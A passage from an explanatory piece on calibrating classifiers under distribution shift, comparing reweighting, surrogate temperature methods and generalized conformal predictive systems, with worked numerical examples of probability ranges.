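| Surrogate adaptive calibration | 0.107 | 0.143 | 0.172 |
| Surrogate temperature scaling | 0.159 | 0.125 | 0.141 |

No method was best on all three, and two of the corrections, CPCS and TransCal, made calibration much worse on the sketches. Reweighting works only if the old data contain some examples like the new ones. Photographs rarely look like sketches, so the estimated weights can be very wrong. For the same reason, if the calibration set contained no foggy images, no weighting of the clear ones could reproduce fog.

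Surrogate adaptive calibration assumes that if mean confidence is the same on two sets, the same temperature suits both. This assumption fails when a model becomes less accurate without becoming less confident. In four of the twelve Office-Home tests, the method had the same ECE as ordinary temperature scaling, as it would if mean confidence had matched the uncorrupted set best. In one of these tests, where a classifier trained on artistic pictures was tested on clip art, both methods had an ECE of 0.28. The method could fail in the same way for satellite encoders whose confidence barely responds to cloud.

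Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Given a thousand unlabelled photographs, a model might classify 900 of them correctly or only 500, and we can't judge which is more likely without assuming something about how the new data relate to the old.

*Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (Jonkers and Ziegel, 2026) extends conformal prediction, whose usual guarantee fails under shift. The method outputs a range of probabilities instead of a single one. If the weights are known, the range is guaranteed to contain a calibrated forecast. If they are known only within limits, the method accounts for that uncertainty by taking the lowest and highest probabilities that any weights within those limits allow.

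Suppose a bin holds 99 old answers, of which 60 were right, and every weight is known to be 1. Counting the new answer first as wrong and then as right gives a range from 60/100 to 61/100. If each true weight could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate, the lower limit gives right answers a weight of 0.5 and all others 2:

30 ÷ (30 + 78 + 2) = 0.27

The upper limit reverses this for the old answers and counts the new one as right with a weight of 2:

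(120 + 2) ÷ (120 + 2 + 19.5) = 0.86

A range from 0.27 to 0.86 is too wide to be much help in deciding whether to trust an answer. More old answers would hardly narrow it, because nearly all of its width comes from uncertainty in the weights. In experiments by Jonkers and Ziegel, the ranges widened under stronger shifts and narrowed as more data made the weights more certain.
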